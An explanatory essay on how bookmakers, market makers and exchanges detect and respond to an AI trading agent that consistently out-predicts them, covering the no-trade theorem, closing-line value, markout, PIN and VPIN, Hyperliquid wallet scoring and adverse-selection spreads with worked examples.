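# How counterparties respond to an AI agent that consistently out-predicts them

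## Why trading against a better predictor loses money, and why people do it

A *counterparty* is the person or firm on the other side of a bet or speculative trade. A *better predictor* is a trader or bettor whose estimates repeatedly beat the prices on offer, and not by luck; finance calls such a trader informed. Bookmakers, currency dealers and stock exchanges have long dealt with better predictors, and their responses range from charging higher prices to closing accounts. An *AI agent* is a system built on an AI model that researches, decides on and places trades with little or no human involvement. An agent that forecasts well will meet counterparties who already have experience with better predictors.

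Suppose Ann offers to bet a dollar at even odds on whether some event will happen, and lets a stranger who is right 90% of the time choose the side. She loses a dollar nine times in ten and wins a dollar once in ten, so she loses 80 cents per bet on average. If she asks for better odds and the stranger puts up $4 against her $1, her average loss falls to 50 cents. At $9 against $1 she breaks even, because a one-in-ten chance of winning $9 balances a nine-in-ten chance of losing $1. But the stranger also breaks even at those odds, and so has no reason to bet.

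In general, if the stranger is right with probability *p* and stakes *r* dollars against Ann's one, Ann's average result is (1 − *p*)*r* − *p* dollars, and the stranger's is the negative of that. Both are zero at *r* = *p*/(1 − *p*). No value of *r* leaves both of them ahead on average, and at the best odds the stranger will accept, Ann only breaks even.

Ann's harder problem is that nobody tells her the 90% figure. If she posts her offer to a crowd, people who think the odds are fair have little reason to accept it, while people who know the odds are wrong have a strong reason to. The people who accept an offer therefore tend to be those who know it is mispriced, which is called *adverse selection*.

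### The no-trade theorem

Milgrom and Stokey (1982) studied a general version of Ann's predicament in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*. They considered a group of traders who have already made every exchange that could benefit one of them without hurting another. Each trader then receives some private information. Milgrom and Stokey proved that no further trading follows, whatever the rules of the market, even though the traders now hold different beliefs.

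The proof assumes that the traders are rational, do not enjoy risk for its own sake, and have no reason to trade except the hope of a favourable bet. It must be *common knowledge* that everyone finds the proposed trade acceptable. That is, each trader knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. The traders must also agree on how to read evidence. The simplest version of the theorem assumes a common prior, meaning that everyone held identical beliefs before the private information arrived. Milgrom and Stokey make a somewhat weaker assumption. Their traders may disagree about how likely an event is, as long as they agree on how likely each piece of evidence would be if the event were going to happen and if it were not. Under these conditions every trader is at best indifferent to the trade, and traders who strictly dislike risk do not trade at all.

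Trading against a better predictor loses money because a counterparty's willingness to trade is evidence that the trade is bad for you. Milgrom and Stokey show this with a one-dollar, even-money bet, which a backer wins if an event happens and an opponent wins if it doesn't. A clue about the event takes one of five values, and each party has only partial information about which one.

| Clue | Chance of this clue with the event happening | Chance of this clue with the event not happening | What the backer learns | What the opponent learns |
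|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 5% | 15% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 5% | 5% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 15% | 5% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 5% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the clue is 3. The backer knows only that it is 3 or 4, which gives the event a two-thirds chance of happening. The opponent knows only that it is 2 or 3, which gives a two-thirds chance that the event will not happen. If neither reasons further, both accept the bet, and each expects to gain 33 cents from the other.

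They cannot both be right, and further reasoning should stop the bet. An opponent who sees clue 1 will refuse, because the event is then 80% likely. So if a backer who learns "1 or 2" still finds a willing opponent, the clue must be 2. The event then happens only a quarter of the time, and the backer should refuse. By the same reasoning, an opponent who learns "4 or 5" should refuse too. A backer who learns "3 or 4" can then infer from the opponent's willingness that the clue is 3, where the chances are even. The bet is then worth nothing to either side, and anyone who dislikes risk even slightly will decline it. Milgrom and Stokey also show that one round of this reasoning is not enough. A backer who only checks that the opponent would accept under either clue 3 or clue 4 learns nothing from the acceptance and goes ahead. Milgrom and Stokey report that the economist Milton Harris named the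 result after Groucho Marx, who would not join any club that would have him.

### Why people trade anyway

People do trade, however. Polymarket and Kalshi are the two largest prediction markets, which are exchanges for contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. Their monthly volume had reached nearly $24 billion by April 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026). Some of the theorem's assumptions must therefore fail, and which ones fail determines who loses money to the better predictor.

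Some traders accept a small average loss because the trade meets another need. A homeowner on a hurricane coast might pay 12 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if a storm strikes, even if the true chance is 10%. She loses 2 cents on average but has money if a storm destroys her roof, so both sides can sensibly agree to the trade. Kalshi's *Who are you trading with?* lists such hedgers among the exchange's three main types of trader and notes that they will typically pay a slight premium. Someone who sells shares to raise cash for a house accepts a small loss for a similar reason.

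Economists disagree about how much trading these needs explain. Black (1986), in *Noise*, argued that they explain little of the trade in individual shares, because a person who wants cash or less exposure to the market can use a money market account or an index fund. He attributed much of the remaining trade to people who trade on noise, either because they mistake it for information or because they like trading. In his account, these people as a group lose money to informed traders, and without them it would not pay anyone to trade on information. Professionals can belong to the losing group too. Dow and Gorton, in *Noise Trading, Delegated Portfolio Management, and Economic Welfare*, observe that a fund manager who can't find a good trade ought to do nothing, but clients cannot tell this from idleness. Some managers therefore trade without a reason, and in Dow and Gorton's model the volume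 of such trades can be large compared with hedging.

There is plenty of evidence that people bet for enjoyment. In the Gambling Commission's *Gambling Survey for Great Britain*, which covers 2025, 69% of gamblers gave fun as at least an occasional reason and 53% gave excitement, though 84% also gave the chance of winning big money. Lottery players make up much of that sample. The evidence on prediction markets is similar but thinner. The American Institute for Boys and Men polled 96 recent users, and half said their main reason was entertainment, while 41% said it was making money.

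Misjudgement is easier to measure, because prices and results are on record. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, studied more than 300,000 contract prices on Kalshi from 2021 to April 2025. Buyers of contracts that cost less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, while buyers of contracts above 50 cents made a small profit. The average return was about minus 20%, but this overstates the loss per dollar spent, because a third of the prices were 10 cents or less and the average counts a 5-cent purchase as heavily as a 95-cent one. The buyers on the two sides of a contract together pay a dollar and receive a dollar, so before fees, the money one side loses by overrating a small chance goes to the other side.

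This money can cover a counterparty's losses to better predictors. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, used 41.6 million Kalshi trades to compare contracts about a single person or company, where somebody may well know the answer, with contracts about broad quantities such as inflation or a stock index. Trades in the single-name contracts carried more information, yet the traders whose standing offers others accepted earned 1.91 cents per contract there, against 0.82 cents in the broad markets. They won on 63.4% of single-name contracts, gaining 16 cents on average when they won and losing 23 cents when they lost. Their profit came from customers who paid too much for YES, and that overpayment was largest in the markets where informed trading was heaviest. The profit depends on a steady supply of such customers, and Bartlett and O'Hara found that it shrank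 when informed traders bought NO.

Most uninformed traders lose modest sums. Pew Research Center followed 11,989 Polymarket accounts for six weeks in May and June 2026. The typical user spent a little over $600 and lost less than $2. The 11% who made at least 1,000 trades typically lost around $140, and 9% of all accounts lost more than $1,000. Winnings are far more concentrated than losses. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* that the top 1% of profitable Polymarket users took 76.5% of the profits. A better predictor in such a market earns a little from each of many people and larger amounts from a minority of heavy losers.

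### Three sources of advantage

A trader can beat the price by knowing something others don't. In February 2026 Kalshi settled a market on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl. Bartlett and O'Hara, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, report that Bezos's stepson had mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, and that fraternity brothers bought NO. The price of YES fell from about 70 cents to 30. Bezos did not attend, so anyone who sold NO at 30 cents lost 70 cents on each contract.

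A trader can also profit from being fast, without secret information or skill at forecasting. When a team scores, everyone watching learns it within seconds, but an offer posted before the goal stays open until its owner withdraws it. Profiting by accepting the outdated offer before then is called *latency arbitrage*.

The remaining source of advantage is better reasoning from facts that anyone can look up. Engelberg, Reed and Ringgenberg (2012), in *How are shorts informed?*, studied short sellers, who profit when a share price falls. Heavy short selling tends to precede poor returns, and they found this relation twice as strong on days with news and four times as strong on days with bad news. They found only weak evidence that short sellers anticipated the news, and concluded that a substantial part of the short sellers' advantage came from interpreting public information well. There is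 a weaker hint of this advantage on Polymarket, where Akey and colleagues judged that insider trading was unlikely to explain the largest winners, but speed and luck remain possible explanations alongside skill.

The defences against a better predictor depend on the source of its advantage. Exchanges can reduce the advantage of speed with a short delay, and can punish the use of secrets, as Kalshi did when a political candidate bet on his own race. Neither measure affects a trader who has read the public record more carefully. Such a trader can also be active in thousands of markets at once, including broad ones where nobody has a decisive secret. Most of the historical evidence on how counterparties respond concerns speed or private information, but a strong AI forecaster's advantage may lie mainly in reasoning. That evidence therefore applies only partly to AI agents, and least well where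 a defence works by detecting speed or secrets.

### Who bears the loss

In most of these markets, a *maker* posts an offer and waits for a *taker* to accept it. Bürgi and colleagues give an example from May 2025, when Kalshi listed a contract on whether US consumer prices had risen by more than 0.3% in April. A taker could buy YES for 32 cents or NO for 72 cents. Buying NO at 72 cents amounts to selling YES at 28, so the gap between the buying and selling prices of YES, the *spread*, was 4 cents. Someone who thought 32 cents was too expensive could become a maker instead by offering 30 cents for YES, at the risk that nobody would accept.

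Who loses to a better predictor depends on who stands behind the offer.

| Counterparty | How it takes part | Who bears the loss to a better predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Bookmaker | Sets odds and accepts the bets itself | The bookmaker |
| Market maker | Continuously offers to buy and to sell, and earns the spread | The market maker at first, then its other customers if it widens the spread |
| Dealer | Quotes prices to clients, whom it usually knows by name, and trades on its own account | The dealer, unless it passes the position on |
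| Exchange | Matches customers with one another and charges fees | The customers on the other side; the exchange keeps its fee |
| Other customers in a betting pool | Put stakes into a common pot that the winners divide | The losing bettors, and the other winners, whose shares shrink |

According to the Gambling Commission's *Definitions and key concepts*, a British betting exchange is not a party to the bets between its customers, while an operator that accepts bets needs a different licence. An exchange can therefore tolerate a winner whom a bookmaker would not, at least until losing customers stop betting there.

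Economists have studied market makers more closely than other counterparties. Jack Treynor, writing as Walter Bagehot in 1971, said that a market maker survives only if it gains more from people who need to trade than it loses to people who trade on information (quoted in *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity*, 2022). *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) formalizes this idea in a model where adverse selection produces a bid-ask spread even if the market maker has no costs and earns no profit.

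The party making the offer is sometimes the better forecaster. *Why are gambling markets organised so differently from financial markets?* (Levitt, 2004) found that bookmakers predicted game results better than their customers did, and took large positions of their own instead of balancing the bets on each side. Akey and colleagues found that successful traders on Polymarket were mostly makers and unsuccessful ones were mostly takers. A better predictor can offer a well-chosen price and wait for others to accept it, and the taker then suffers adverse selection.

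A counterparty can always protect itself by refusing to trade with anyone, but a bookmaker or market maker that does so has no business left. Those that stay open can:

- charge every customer more, so that the uninformed cover the losses to the informed;
- limit the winner's stakes, or refuse the winner altogether;
- sort incoming orders and accept only those that seem safe to fill;
- slow the venue down, so that makers have time to withdraw outdated offers;
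- learn from the winner, by copying the trades or paying for the forecasts.

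## How a counterparty finds out that it is being out-predicted

A counterparty must recognise the better predictor before it can limit a winner, sort orders or copy a good trader. Looking at who has been winning can be slow, because luck affects results so strongly that a bookmaker who relied on them might need thousands of bets to recognise a good bettor.

### Why profit is a slow signal

Suppose a customer bets a dollar at a time at even odds and has a 3% edge, so she wins 51.5% of her bets and makes an average of 3 cents per bet. Each bet gains or loses a dollar, so the standard deviation of a single result, which measures how far results typically stray from their average, is about $1. The standard error of her average result over *n* bets is therefore about 1/√*n* dollars. By a common rule of thumb, an average counts as evidence of skill once it is two standard errors above zero. An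 average of 3 cents reaches that point after (2/0.03)², or about 4,444, bets. In general, the number of bets needed for a signal with average μ and standard deviation σ per bet is (2σ/μ)².

Even after 4,444 bets, this customer has only an even chance of passing the test, because luck is as likely to leave her below her average as above it. About 2.3% of customers with no edge will also pass. Long odds require more bets. At 9 to 1, the standard deviation is about $3 per dollar staked, so the same 3% edge takes 40,000 bets to show. Ann's stranger, who was right 90% of the time, would stand out within a dozen bets, but few real customers have an edge that large.

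### Closing-line value

Bookmakers change their odds until an event starts, as news arrives and customers bet. The final odds are the *closing line*. Buchdahl, in *Closing Line Value (CLV) demystified by expert Joseph Buchdahl*, argues that closing odds should be the most accurate of all, because they reflect the most news and the most money. A bookmaker can therefore judge a bet by the odds at the close, without using the result. *Closing-line value* is the percentage by which the customer's odds beat the closing odds:

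closing-line value = (odds taken ÷ fair closing odds) − 1

The odds here are decimal odds, the total payout per dollar staked. A customer who took 2.10 on a team whose fair closing odds were 2.00 has a closing-line value of 5%. Fair closing odds are the closing odds with the bookmaker's profit margin removed. If they are accurate, closing-line value equals the customer's expected profit as a percentage of the stake.

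The measure works faster because it varies far less than profit. Buchdahl puts its standard deviation at about 0.1 per bet, compared with 1.00 for profit at even odds. For a bettor with a steadier advantage, with an assumed standard deviation of 0.04, about seven bets are enough.

| What the bookmaker tracks | Average per bet | Standard deviation | Bets needed for two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
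| Profit at even odds | 3% | 100% | 4,444 |
| Closing-line value, Buchdahl's figure | 3% | 10% | 44 |
| Closing-line value, steadier bettor | 3% | 4% | 7 |

In practice a bookmaker would want more than seven bets, since it has to estimate the standard deviation from the same small sample. Even so, if an AI agent placed 100 bets a day, the bookmaker could detect a 3% edge within a day from the agent's closing-line value, but would need about six weeks to detect it from the agent's profits.

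Some evidence suggests that a good bookmaker's odds are a reliable yardstick for judging bets. The bookmaker Pinnacle accepts skilled bettors instead of restricting them, and Buchdahl considers its odds the most accurate. He reports on nearly 20,000 bets placed with other bookmakers whenever their odds were better than Pinnacle's fair odds. The bets made a profit of 3.4%, against 4.0% expected. Networked's *A view from the Pinnacle* applied a similar rule to 31,247 football bets over 14 seasons and found a return of 3.6%, against 3.8% expected. The two checks are not independent, because Networked used Buchdahl's data, and Buchdahl was writing for a company that sells alerts about Pinnacle's odds. Both also used odds from before the close, so they support the closing line as a yardstick only indirectly.

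A customer can beat the closing line, meaning the odds offered just before a game starts, and still lose money. Whelan's *The Truth about Closing Line Value* compares odds from American bookmakers on 3,670 professional basketball games with the median odds just before each game. About half the quotes were better than the closing odds, but only the best tenth made a meaningful profit, of 11.4%. The next tenth beat the closing odds by 5% on average but returned just 0.2%. The bookmakers' margin of about 4.5%, which Whelan did not remove from the closing odds, accounts for nearly all of the gap between those two figures, since 1.05 × 0.955 is about 1.003. A bookmaker that doesn't correct for its margin will mistake some customers who make no profit for a threat to its own profits.

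Closing-line value fails to identify some of the best forecasters. Buchdahl notes that bettors with new models may not beat the closing line at first, because the odds do not yet reflect what they know. If an AI agent works out a better estimate that nobody else reaches before the event starts, the odds may never move towards it. The bookmaker would then have to judge the agent by its profits alone, which would take thousands of bets. Conversely, if a bookmaker shortens its odds after every large bet, a large bettor will appear to beat the closing line whether or not the bets were good.

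### Markout

Most financial trades have no event at which betting stops, so dealers and market makers check the price a fixed time after the trade instead. The *markout* is how far the price has moved in the taker's favour by then:

markout = 10,000 × *q* × (*m*₁ − *m*₀) ÷ *m*₀

The midpoint between the best buying and selling prices just before the trade is *m*₀, the midpoint a fixed time later, perhaps ten seconds, is *m*₁, and *q* is +1 if the taker bought and −1 if it sold. Multiplying by 10,000 converts the result to basis points, or hundredths of a percent.

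Suppose the midpoint is $100.00 and a market maker sells at $100.01. Ten seconds later the midpoint is $100.03, a markout of 3 basis points. The maker earned 1 basis point by selling above the midpoint and lost 3 when the price moved, for a net loss of 2. Orders that tend to have positive markouts are called *toxic flow*. The term refers to their effect on whoever fills them, not the taker's motives.

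Whether a client appears to out-predict its broker depends heavily on the measure used. Cartea, Duran-Martin and Sánchez-Betancourt (2023), in *Detecting Toxic Flow*, studied 462,023 euro–dollar trades that six clients made with the broker LMAX in 2022. They counted a trade as toxic if the client could have closed it at a profit at any moment within a given window. Only 6.6% of trades were toxic within one second, but 71% were within 70 seconds. The six clients also looked much alike at 70 seconds, with between 64% and 75% of each client's trades counted as toxic. Exchange rates fluctuate, so almost any trade will be briefly in profit given enough time. A markout avoids this problem because it uses the price at one chosen moment, when a client trading at random is as likely to be behind as ahead.

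Cartea and colleagues also tried to predict which trades would become toxic. Their predictions were substantially worse when they left out who the client was and what the client had done before. A broker has this information, but a market maker on an anonymous exchange does not.

### Inferring informed trading from anonymous orders

A maker who cannot identify its counterparties can still count purchases and sales. Economists have used such counts to estimate the *probability of informed trading*, or PIN. Easley, Lopez de Prado and O'Hara (2012), in *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World*, set out the underlying model. On any given day there is news with probability α. Uninformed buyers place ε orders a day on average, and uninformed sellers place another ε. If there is news, informed traders add μ orders on average, all of them purchases if the news is good and all of them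 sales if it is bad. The share of orders that come from informed traders is then:

PIN = αμ ÷ (αμ + 2ε)

The researcher takes the numbers of purchases and sales on each day and looks for the values of α, μ and ε that make those numbers most likely. Roughly speaking, ordinary days determine ε, the size of the excess on lopsided days determines μ, and how often lopsided days occur determines α. For example, suppose a share normally attracts 40 purchases and 40 sales a day, but on 40% of days there are 50 extra orders on one side. Then αμ is 20 and PIN is 20 ÷ 100, or 20%. *Liquidity Premium and Investment Horizons* (2026) recounts an early finding that PIN is lower for heavily traded shares.

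Easley and colleagues argued that this daily method did not suit markets where computers trade thousands of times an hour. Their replacement, volume-synchronized PIN (VPIN), divides trading into buckets of equal volume instead of equal time. Each bucket's score is the absolute difference between the volume bought and the volume sold, divided by the total. A bucket with 700 contracts bought and 300 sold scores 0.4. VPIN is the average score over recent buckets. *Optimal Execution with Dynamic Order Flow Imbalance* (2014) gives the recommended settings as 50 buckets, each holding a fiftieth of a day's volume, so the average covers about a day.

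Trading records often omit whether the buyer or the seller was the taker. *Learning Financial Networks with High-frequency Trade Data* (2022) notes this omission in a standard US database. Easley and colleagues therefore estimated the taker's side from the price. When the price rose sharply over a short interval, they counted most of the volume in that interval as buying. They reported that high VPIN predicted large price swings. In earlier work, they had argued that it gave warning of the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within the hour. They had applied for a patent on VPIN and disclosed a financial interest in it.

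Andersen and Bondarenko (2014), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, concluded that VPIN predicted short-run volatility poorly and that what predictive power it had came mainly from a mechanical link with trading intensity. Their *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute* (2013) explains the problem further. Large price changes tend to follow other large price changes, and Easley and colleagues' method infers buying and selling from the size of price changes. VPIN would therefore predict volatility even if it contained no information about who was trading. Once Andersen and Bondarenko controlled for current volume and volatility, VPIN added no predictive power. They also found that VPIN was high but not extraordinary when the flash crash began, since two versions of the measure had gone higher on 4.3% and 8.1% of earlier days.

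Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014), in a rejoinder also titled *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, called this conclusion incorrect and said that their critics "attack a methodology we do not advocate". They cited independent research, including a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study which found that volatility was above average in 93% of cases after VPIN exceeded its 99th percentile. Andersen and Bondarenko replied with a simpler test on S&P 500 futures. They found that after current volatility exceeded its own 95th percentile, later volatility was above average every time. Their test covered fewer assets, which were perhaps easier to predict, but it shows that a 93% success rate means little by itself. They say that none of the studies cited in VPIN's defence compared it with plain volatility. Andersen and Bondarenko have the stronger case on whether VPIN adds anything to plain volatility.

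Both measures can also mislead because, as *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) points out, a pension fund that splits one large purchase into hundreds of small ones produces lopsided trading too, although it may know nothing special. Even an accurate PIN or VPIN is one number for a whole market, so a maker could use it to decide when to be cautious but not to identify the better predictor.

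### Wallet histories on Hyperliquid

A maker can learn much more when each order carries a lasting label. *Public Trader Identity* (Zhai, 2026) studies Hyperliquid, the largest decentralised exchange for perpetual futures, which are non-expiring contracts on an asset's price. Hyperliquid publishes every order, cancellation, rejection and trade with the address of the wallet (account) behind it. The paper's data for the ten busiest markets from 1 to 27 July 2026 contain 14.3 million taker orders, worth $84.3 billion, from 147,113 wallets.

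Zhai scored the 2,314 wallets with at least 100 orders by their average ten-second markout in the bitcoin, ether and solana markets over 1–10 July, giving larger orders more weight. Zhai then fixed the ranking and compared it with the next ten days. The rank correlation between the two periods was 0.52, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. Because ten days of trading is a noisy sample, Zhai estimates that even a perfectly stable trait would have produced a correlation of only 0.65 to 0.68.

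Wallets with high scores tended to keep them. The highest tenth averaged a markout of 2.56 basis points in the first period and 2.20 in the second. The lowest tenth went from −1.13 to 0.27, which suggests that bad scores mostly reflected chance. Most of the harm came from a small group. After Zhai adjusted for the market, the time, order size, volatility and the spread, markouts were flat across the lowest three-quarters of wallets and reached 3.11 basis points in the top 5% of scored wallets, which is about 116 of all 147,113.

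These amounts are large for a market maker. The average spread in the three markets was between 0.2 and 0.62 basis points, so a maker earned at most about 0.3 basis points on a trade and lost 2.20 when it filled an order from the top tenth. But the median taker fee was 4.5 basis points, so a wallet that paid it and closed its position after ten seconds would typically have lost money too. Markout measures the cost to the maker, which can be well above the taker's profit.

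Zhai also tested whether wallet histories improve price forecasts. A model using ten standard measures of anonymous prices, quotes and trades explained 10.88% of the variation in one-second price changes (its R²) during 21–27 July, a week Zhai had kept out of the scoring and fitting. Adding the activity of the top tenth of wallets raised this to 12.31%, a relative gain of 13.2%. To check that the ranking mattered, Zhai repeated the test with 200 groups of other wallets that had similar volumes and numbers of orders. The top tenth had added 1.44 percentage points, while the best of these groups added 0.88 and the average group 0.64, so a little under half of the gain came from being able to follow large, active accounts.

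The gain is useful but modest. It was 6.0% with a more flexible forecasting model, and with the original model it shrank to 3.0% at a thirty-second horizon. It was larger when trades took place, which is when makers lose money. Zhai found similar results in data from December 2025, with a rank correlation of 0.47 and a gain of 14.6%, but did not test whether a maker could profit from the forecasts after fees and delays.

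One trader may control several wallets, and one wallet may hold several people's money. A high markout doesn't prove that a trader has private information, since the price may move because the trader keeps buying or because others react to the purchase. Zhai found that the gains persisted for at least five minutes, which suggests they were not just a temporary effect of the orders. The gains could also come from speed, which is harder to rule out. Wallets in the top tenth traded in the direction of prices elsewhere only 41.3% of the time, which is evidence against slow latency arbitrage. But Zhai's outside prices could be ten seconds old, so the data might not reveal a trader with an advantage of a fraction of a second.

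Zhai's horizons also make some better predictors easier to detect than others. An agent that correctly judges an election three months away may have no measurable markout after ten seconds or five minutes. Its counterparties would have to wait for the price to move toward its forecast, and if that happened only when the votes were counted, they would again have to judge the agent by its profits.

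### False positives

Any test that a counterparty applies to many customers will pick out some who were merely lucky. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) used a sample of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts. If each had a long betting record and no skill, about 39,000 would still have profits more than two standard errors above average. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) therefore recommends raising the standard of proof when testing many accounts at once, and allowing for bets that win or lose together. For example, fifty purchases of the same election contract should count more like one bet than fifty.

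The number of suspected cases depends heavily on the test. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* describes two attempts to find informed trading on Polymarket. One flagged 210,718 combinations of a wallet and a market, and the other identified 1,950 accounts that may have used non-public information. The counts use different units, so they do not contradict each other, but they would lead to very different numbers of investigations.

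A test that detects skill does not identify its source. The study behind the 1,950 accounts also classed 54,477 as skilled. According to *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026), these include sports bettors, weather modellers, traders who exploit price differences, and some whose profits are consistent with inside information.

Some customers cost a bookmaker money without predicting anything. A customer who bets only with promotional free bets or improved odds will show an excellent closing-line value, and so will one who compares bookmakers and takes whichever odds are out of line. *Beating the bookies with their own numbers* (2017) describes researchers who used the bookmakers' own odds to choose their bets and had their accounts severely limited within a few months. A bookmaker that only wants to stop losing money doesn't need to distinguish these customers from forecasters,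 but one that wants to learn from its customers' bets does, because a customer who collects bonuses has no forecast to copy.

A counterparty's mistaken judgment that it is being out-predicted can last. The Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2025) includes a staff analysis that found that customers who consistently beat the closing line (the final odds before an event) were more likely to have their maximum bets reduced. Over the following six months, most customers' limits did not change, even when their closing-line value changed substantially. The gambling news site InGame reports that the commissioners were concerned about customers who are limited despite not taking advantage of bookmakers.

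### What anonymity protects

In standard models of trading, better predictors profit because market makers cannot tell their orders from anybody else's. Anonymity therefore protects these traders' profits at the expense of market makers and uninformed traders. But some uninformed traders also need anonymity, such as a fund that must sell shares quickly to repay its investors. Anyone who learns of the sale can sell first and buy back at a lower price. Zhai cites a 2019 study by Barbon and colleagues in which brokers leaked such sales and other clients traded against the selling funds.

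Other uninformed traders do better when market makers recognise them as uninformed. If a trader can convince makers that her estimate is no better than theirs, they have less reason to charge her for adverse selection. Zhai cites a 2026 study by Barone and Lillo, which found that disclosing trading plans on Hyperliquid lowered costs.

An AI agent with a single account at a bookmaker or broker has little anonymity, and the more it bets, the faster it builds the record that identifies it. On an exchange like Hyperliquid, it could spread its orders over many wallets. Zhai's method scores only wallets with at least 100 orders, so it would not score an agent that placed fewer than 100 from each.

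## How market makers widen prices for everyone

A market maker on an anonymous exchange may suspect that some customers are better predictors but be unable to tell which ones. It offers everybody the same prices, so it protects itself by widening its spread. Its uninformed customers then pay more to trade, which covers what it loses to the better predictors.

The idea goes back to Treynor's 1971 article. Brigida (2022) notes in *The Only Game in Town Trader Description* that the article divides the market maker's profitable customers into liquidity traders, who buy and sell for ordinary investment reasons, and noise traders, who wrongly think they have special information. In a reprint of the article, *The Only Game in Town*, Treynor (1995) explains that the spread makes random trading unprofitable, so a trader with only a little information may lose money too. He was correcting a common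 mistake, in which some investors reason that shares picked at random are as likely to make money as to lose it, and that any information at all should therefore put them ahead.

### Quotes as free options

Copeland and Galai (1983), in *Information Effects on the Bid-Ask Spread*, expressed the idea mathematically by treating each quote as an option, a right to trade at a fixed price that the holder may use or ignore. A market maker that offers to sell a share at $100.10 gives every trader the right to buy at that price, and its offer to buy at $99.90 gives them the right to sell. Most traders use these rights for reasons unrelated to the share's value, but one who learns that the share is worth $101 buys at $100.10 and gains 90 cents.

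Suppose a market maker offers a share at 10 cents above its value, and each minute there is a 1% chance that good news raises the value by $1 and somebody buys before the market maker can change its price. Leaving the offer open for a minute then costs the market maker 0.9 cents per share on average. If the news raises the value by $2, the average cost more than doubles to 1.9 cents. In Copeland and Galai's model, the market maker sets its spread by weighing such losses against the revenue from other customers. The spread is wider for shares with higher or more volatile prices, and narrower in busier markets.

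### The break-even price

Glosten and Milgrom added competition. If a market maker expects to profit from a trade, a rival will offer a slightly better price, so in their model every trade has an expected profit of zero. The selling price, or *ask*, must then equal the market maker's best estimate of the asset's value given that somebody wants to buy. The buying price, or *bid*, must equal its best estimate given that somebody wants to sell.

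The simplest case is a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, when the market maker thinks the chances are even. A share μ of traders are better predictors, who each choose the right side with probability *q*. The others buy or sell at random. The next trader buys with probability

- μ*q* + (1 − μ)/2 if the event is going to happen;
- μ(1 − *q*) + (1 − μ)/2 if it is not.

These two probabilities add up to 1. Because the event was equally likely to happen or not, the chance that it will happen, given a purchase, is simply the first of them. Rearranged, it gives

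ask = ½ + μ(*q* − ½)

and, by symmetry, the bid is ½ − μ(*q* − ½).

If better predictors are right 90% of the time, the ask is 54 cents when they make up a tenth of traders and 70 cents when they make up half. At 54 cents, an uninformed buyer loses an average of 4 cents, while a better predictor gains an average of 36 because the contracts she buys are worth 90 on average. Nine uninformed traders together lose the 36 cents that one better predictor gains, and the market maker breaks even.

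Real spreads cover the market maker's running costs as well as adverse selection, and Glosten and Milgrom found that the two parts affect prices differently. When a spread covers only costs, trades don't change the market maker's estimate of the value, so prices bounce between the bid and the ask, and a rise tends to precede a fall. When a spread covers only adverse selection, each purchase raises the estimate to the price just paid, and the bounce disappears. *Components of the bid/ask spread* (Glosten and Harris, 1988) calls this second part the adverse-selection component.

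### How a market closes

The random traders in this example buy or sell whatever the price. Glosten and Milgrom show that a market with such customers never closes. A higher ask reduces the market maker's loss to each better predictor and increases its gain from everyone else, so it can always find an ask high enough to break even. Most people, however, will stop trading if the spread gets too wide.

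Suppose, then, that uninformed traders differ in how large a half-spread they will put up with, and that their limits are spread evenly between 0 and 20 cents. At a half-spread of *s* dollars, a fraction 1 − 5*s* of them still trade, and each pays the market maker *s*. For every uninformed trader there are *m* better predictors. The market maker loses *q* − ½ − *s* to each of these, because it sells them a contract worth *q* for ½ + *s*. It breaks even when

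*s*(1 − 5*s*) = *m*(*q* − ½ − *s*), or *s*(1 + *m* − 5*s*) = *m*(*q* − ½).

With ten better predictors for every hundred uninformed traders (*m* = 0.1) and *q* = 0.9, the half-spread is about 4.6 cents, and 77% of the uninformed traders keep trading. With twenty per hundred and the same *q*, no half-spread solves the equation.

Suppose a market maker starts by assuming that everyone will trade. In each round, it sets the half-spread that would have broken even with the previous round's customers, and then some of those customers leave.

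| Round | Half-spread, *m* = 0.1 | Uninformed traders left | Half-spread, *m* = 0.2 | Uninformed traders left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 cents | 82% | 6.7 cents | 67% |
| 2 | 4.4 | 78% | 9.2 | 54% |
| 3 | 4.5 | 77% | 10.8 | 46% |
| 4 | 4.6 | 77% | 12.2 | 39% |
| 5 | 4.6 | 77% | 13.5 | 32% |
| 6 | 4.6 | 77% | 15.2 | 24% |
| 7 | 4.6 | 77% | 18.3 | 9% |
| 8 | 4.6 | 77% | 27.9 | 0% |

With *m* = 0.1, each increase drives away fewer customers than the one before, and the price settles. With *m* = 0.2, each increase drives away so many that the remaining customers cannot cover the losses, so the market maker has to raise the price again. By the eighth round only better predictors are left, and the market maker always loses money trading with them alone. Even with no competitors, its best half-spread would be 12 cents, and it would still lose 0.8 cents for every uninformed trader who was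 there at the start.

A small improvement in the better predictors' accuracy can close the market. The next table keeps *m* at 0.2 and varies *q*. Its last column gives the better predictors' combined profit divided by the original number of uninformed traders.

| Accuracy of better predictors | Half-spread | Uninformed traders left | Better predictors' combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.0 cents | 80% | 3.2 cents |
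| 80% | 7.1 | 64% | 4.6 |
| 85% | 10.0 | 50% | 5.0 |
| 86% | 12.0 | 40% | 4.8 |
| 90% | none | 0% | 0 |

The better predictors' profit comes entirely from the uninformed traders, who will pay at most 5 cents each in total. Accuracy above 85% therefore reduces the better predictors' profit, and above 86% the market shuts down even though 40% of the uninformed traders are still willing to trade. These thresholds depend on how wide a spread the uninformed traders are assumed to tolerate. If they were hedgers with a pressing need to trade, the market would survive much more accurate predictors.

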